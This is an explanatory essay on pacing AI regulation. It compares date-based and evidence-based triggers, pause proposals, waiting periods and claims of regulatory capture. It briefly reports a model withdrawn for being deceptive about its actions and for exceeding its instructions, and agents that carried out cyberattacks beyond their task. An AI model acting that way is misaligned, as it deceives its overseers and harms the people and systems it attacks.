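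Americans debating China may be making the opposite mistake, reading too much into one recent event. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Zilan Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many people in Washington are still reacting to that shock, although Chinese models have consistently ranked behind American ones in evaluations over the past year. Qian gives evidence about perceptions but doesn't link them to any particular decision.

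Clear cases may be scarce partly because laws seldom cite capability figures. The EU's list of high-risk uses would be much the same however well AI screened job applicants. Rules that contain a technical number, such as a compute threshold, depend far more on evidence that goes out of date.

### Rules tied to dates and rules tied to evidence

Governments and companies have used several kinds of trigger for tightening or loosening control.

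| Measure | What decides when control changes |
|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules | Fixed dates in 2027 and 2028 |
| Commission's 2025 proposal | Availability of standards, with a final date |
| SB 53's definitions | Yearly review, then a vote by legislators |
| Utah's prescribing pilot | Number of patients treated |
| Anthropic's own waiting period | 14 days after training a new frontier model |
| OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra | Results of safety tests |

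Dates are easy to check and hard to manipulate, but the same interval can contain very different amounts of change. The EU postponed its first group of high-risk rules by 16 months. Over that period, time horizons would grow about fivefold if they doubled every seven months, but more than twentyfold at METR's latest rate.

Utah's pilot reduces physician supervision of a medical AI system as it treats more patients. In October 2026 the state let Nolla Health's AI system issue new acne prescriptions from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews the AI's decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient. From then on, physicians check a weekly sample. Close supervision therefore lasts longer if few patients sign up.

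Simple statistics show how much those numbers can prove. If an AI makes no serious error in *n* independent cases, one can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about

3 / *n*

so 100 patients without a serious error would leave room for a rate of up to 3%, and 500 would reduce that to 0.6%. That may be acceptable for acne cream but not for blood thinners. A count of patients also guarantees only that the evidence exists, not that it was favourable, so a good rule needs a limit on errors as well. And if the company replaces the underlying model after patient 300, the earlier results say less about the new one. Restarting the count after a major change would fix this, at the price of discouraging improvements.

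The argument over whether to pause frontier AI development for a fixed period or in response to evidence goes back to March 2023, when an open letter asked companies to stop training the largest models for six months. Later that year, in Marketplace's *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?*, the researcher Jonas Schuett proposed that developers pause only when a model fails specific safety tests. There could then be many pauses, each lasting until the problem was resolved. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes a similar "if-then" approach, with thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research and incentives for companies that exceed one to move resources into safer work. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, argues that nobody can time a single pause correctly, and prefers adjustable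 measures such as a tax whose rate changes with the evidence.

In October 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to exceed its instructions, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. In August, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release while it secured its research systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI made both decisions voluntarily, based on its own assessment of the evidence.

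A law based on evidence needs measurements that companies can't easily dispute or game. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, which fairly describes METR's trouble with its hardest tasks. Mowshowitz adds that a company could write a risk report that satisfies the law but reveals little, and notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy. Companies can't easily dispute or game a date, which is a good reason to use dates as a backstop when the evidence is late or contested, as the Commission proposed.

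### Waits measured in days

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law that would combine testing with a waiting period. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test frontier models, and the government could block a dangerous one. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a model significantly more capable than its predecessors to help improve future models. This would give people time to study the model first, and an agency could extend the wait. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

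Anthropic has adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day version that exempts safety research. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making models reliably do what people intend).

The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

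The delay is small because only pretraining stops. Researchers continue to test algorithms, build training data and improve existing models, and they can use what they learn when the run begins. They mainly lose the early help and extra ability that the new model would have provided. Losing two or three days out of 42 slows overall progress by roughly 5% to 7% during those six weeks. If all research had stopped, the delay would have been close to the full 42 days.

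Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reports that most participants in a debate about the six-month AI pause proposed in 2023 expected companies to need more than six months of preparation before their next big training run anyway. Chips would also keep improving during a pause, so progress might jump when it ended.

A waiting period that applies to every new model has a larger effect. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A 60-to-90-day wait would postpone the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five. With a constant wait, the model researchers use is always older than the newest one by the length of the wait, so the first milestone slips by about that much. Once AI does most of the research, a delay to one model also delays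 its successor, which may be why the second milestone slips further. These estimates are medians from wide distributions, and those for the longer wait assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei says that smaller-scale research will offset some, but by no means all, of the six-week delay. He also calls the delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay can be substantial for Anthropic's position in the market even if it postpones dangerous AI by only days. Rivals did not wait, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18.

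The number of days by which the delay postpones new capabilities is also an incomplete measure of what it achieves. Dozens of Anthropic's engineers have moved from making models more capable to working on safety, security and compliance, and more than 100 other employees are following. If they use the time well, the next model will be safer even if it arrives almost as soon as it would have without the delay. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if security has not improved enough by January, so its length depends partly on evidence.

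### The case for ordinary policy

Many people doubt that AI's speed calls for unusual laws. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this most fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Companies can improve a model in months, but a hospital or factory that adopts one has to retrain staff, change procedures and settle who is responsible for mistakes. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked.

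If AI affects society only as fast as people adopt it, governments have time to learn from experience and adjust rules, as they did for earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, meaning measures such as better cybersecurity that limit damage whatever its source. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, which could concentrate power and create a single point of failure.

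In an August 2024 survey, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now more than two years old, and AI companies' revenue has since grown far beyond most forecasts. The distinction between AI's capabilities and its adoption has held up better than the figures. The EU's high-risk rules mostly concern AI that an employer, bank or hospital must choose to install, so delaying them by 16 months is much less alarming than the growth in capabilities over the same period would suggest.

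The argument is weaker for harms that don't depend on wide adoption by institutions such as hospitals and banks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei changed his position partly because of an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face, in which AI agents carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task. AI companies also adopt their own products quickly. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that better defences would still limit the damage from attacks. But if AI speeds up its own development, governments may have less time to build those defences than they had with electricity.

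### Who benefits from talk of speed

Claims about speed can serve the people who make them. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, Axios reported in December. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, similarly argued that leading companies can afford large legal teams, so they could write the rules and keep newcomers out, Freedom Bunker reports. He also objected that Amodei talks at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would control it.

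Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. It went public on November 19, raising $81.3 billion, and Amodei published the plan eleven days later. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei first called for slower progress in September, some readers suspected a marketing ploy ahead of the share sale. Amodei also argued then that companies should agree on standards among themselves while legislators caught up. Companies would benefit from the pacing problem if "the law is too slow" became a permanent reason for them to set their own standards.

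But Amodei's plan doesn't fit the charge of regulatory capture very well. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would hold back the leading companies and let others catch up. Amodei also opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the rules. Capture remains possible, particularly if only the largest companies can afford mandatory evaluators. Legislators could test for it by checking whether the proposed thresholds would cover small firms and impose costs on them.

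Some people also cite the speed of AI progress as a reason not to delay. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes Sacks as saying that the US is only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts". This assumes that each month of American delay shortens the lead by a month. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes that, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. It puts China six to seven months behind, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not follow so closely. If American companies held back new models for longer, Chinese companies would also wait longer for models to learn from. Limits on American computing power or research would reduce the lead more, though probably not eliminate it, according to the article.

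### Delay as a choice

Supporters of early action reply that a government that waits has also made a decision, with its own costs. Their reasoning can be put as a simple comparison. Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real, *L* the extra harm from dealing with it late, and *C* the cost of acting now. Acting now is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > *C*

For example, suppose acting late would add $200 billion of harm and preparing now costs $2 billion. Preparation is worthwhile if the probability exceeds 1%. But if acting now means a long pause, costing $100 billion in lost medical and economic progress, the probability has to exceed 50%. These figures are invented, but they show why people who agree about the danger can still disagree about a pause. *C* should also include the risk that officials misuse a new power or keep it after the danger has passed.

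In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, so they look for measures with a low *C*. These would do little harm if the danger never appears, wouldn't slow the spread of existing AI and wouldn't put cautious companies at a disadvantage. One example is giving the government more information about automated research. The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which has 1,386 signatures, likewise calls for tools that would make it possible to slow AI, but doesn't call for using them yet.

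The EU's delay is a reason for governments to train inspectors and design tests before they have proof of danger. The EU passed its high-risk rules two years before they were due to apply, and still lacked the standards and authorities to enforce them. A government that waited for proof would face the same shortage, with less time to fix it.
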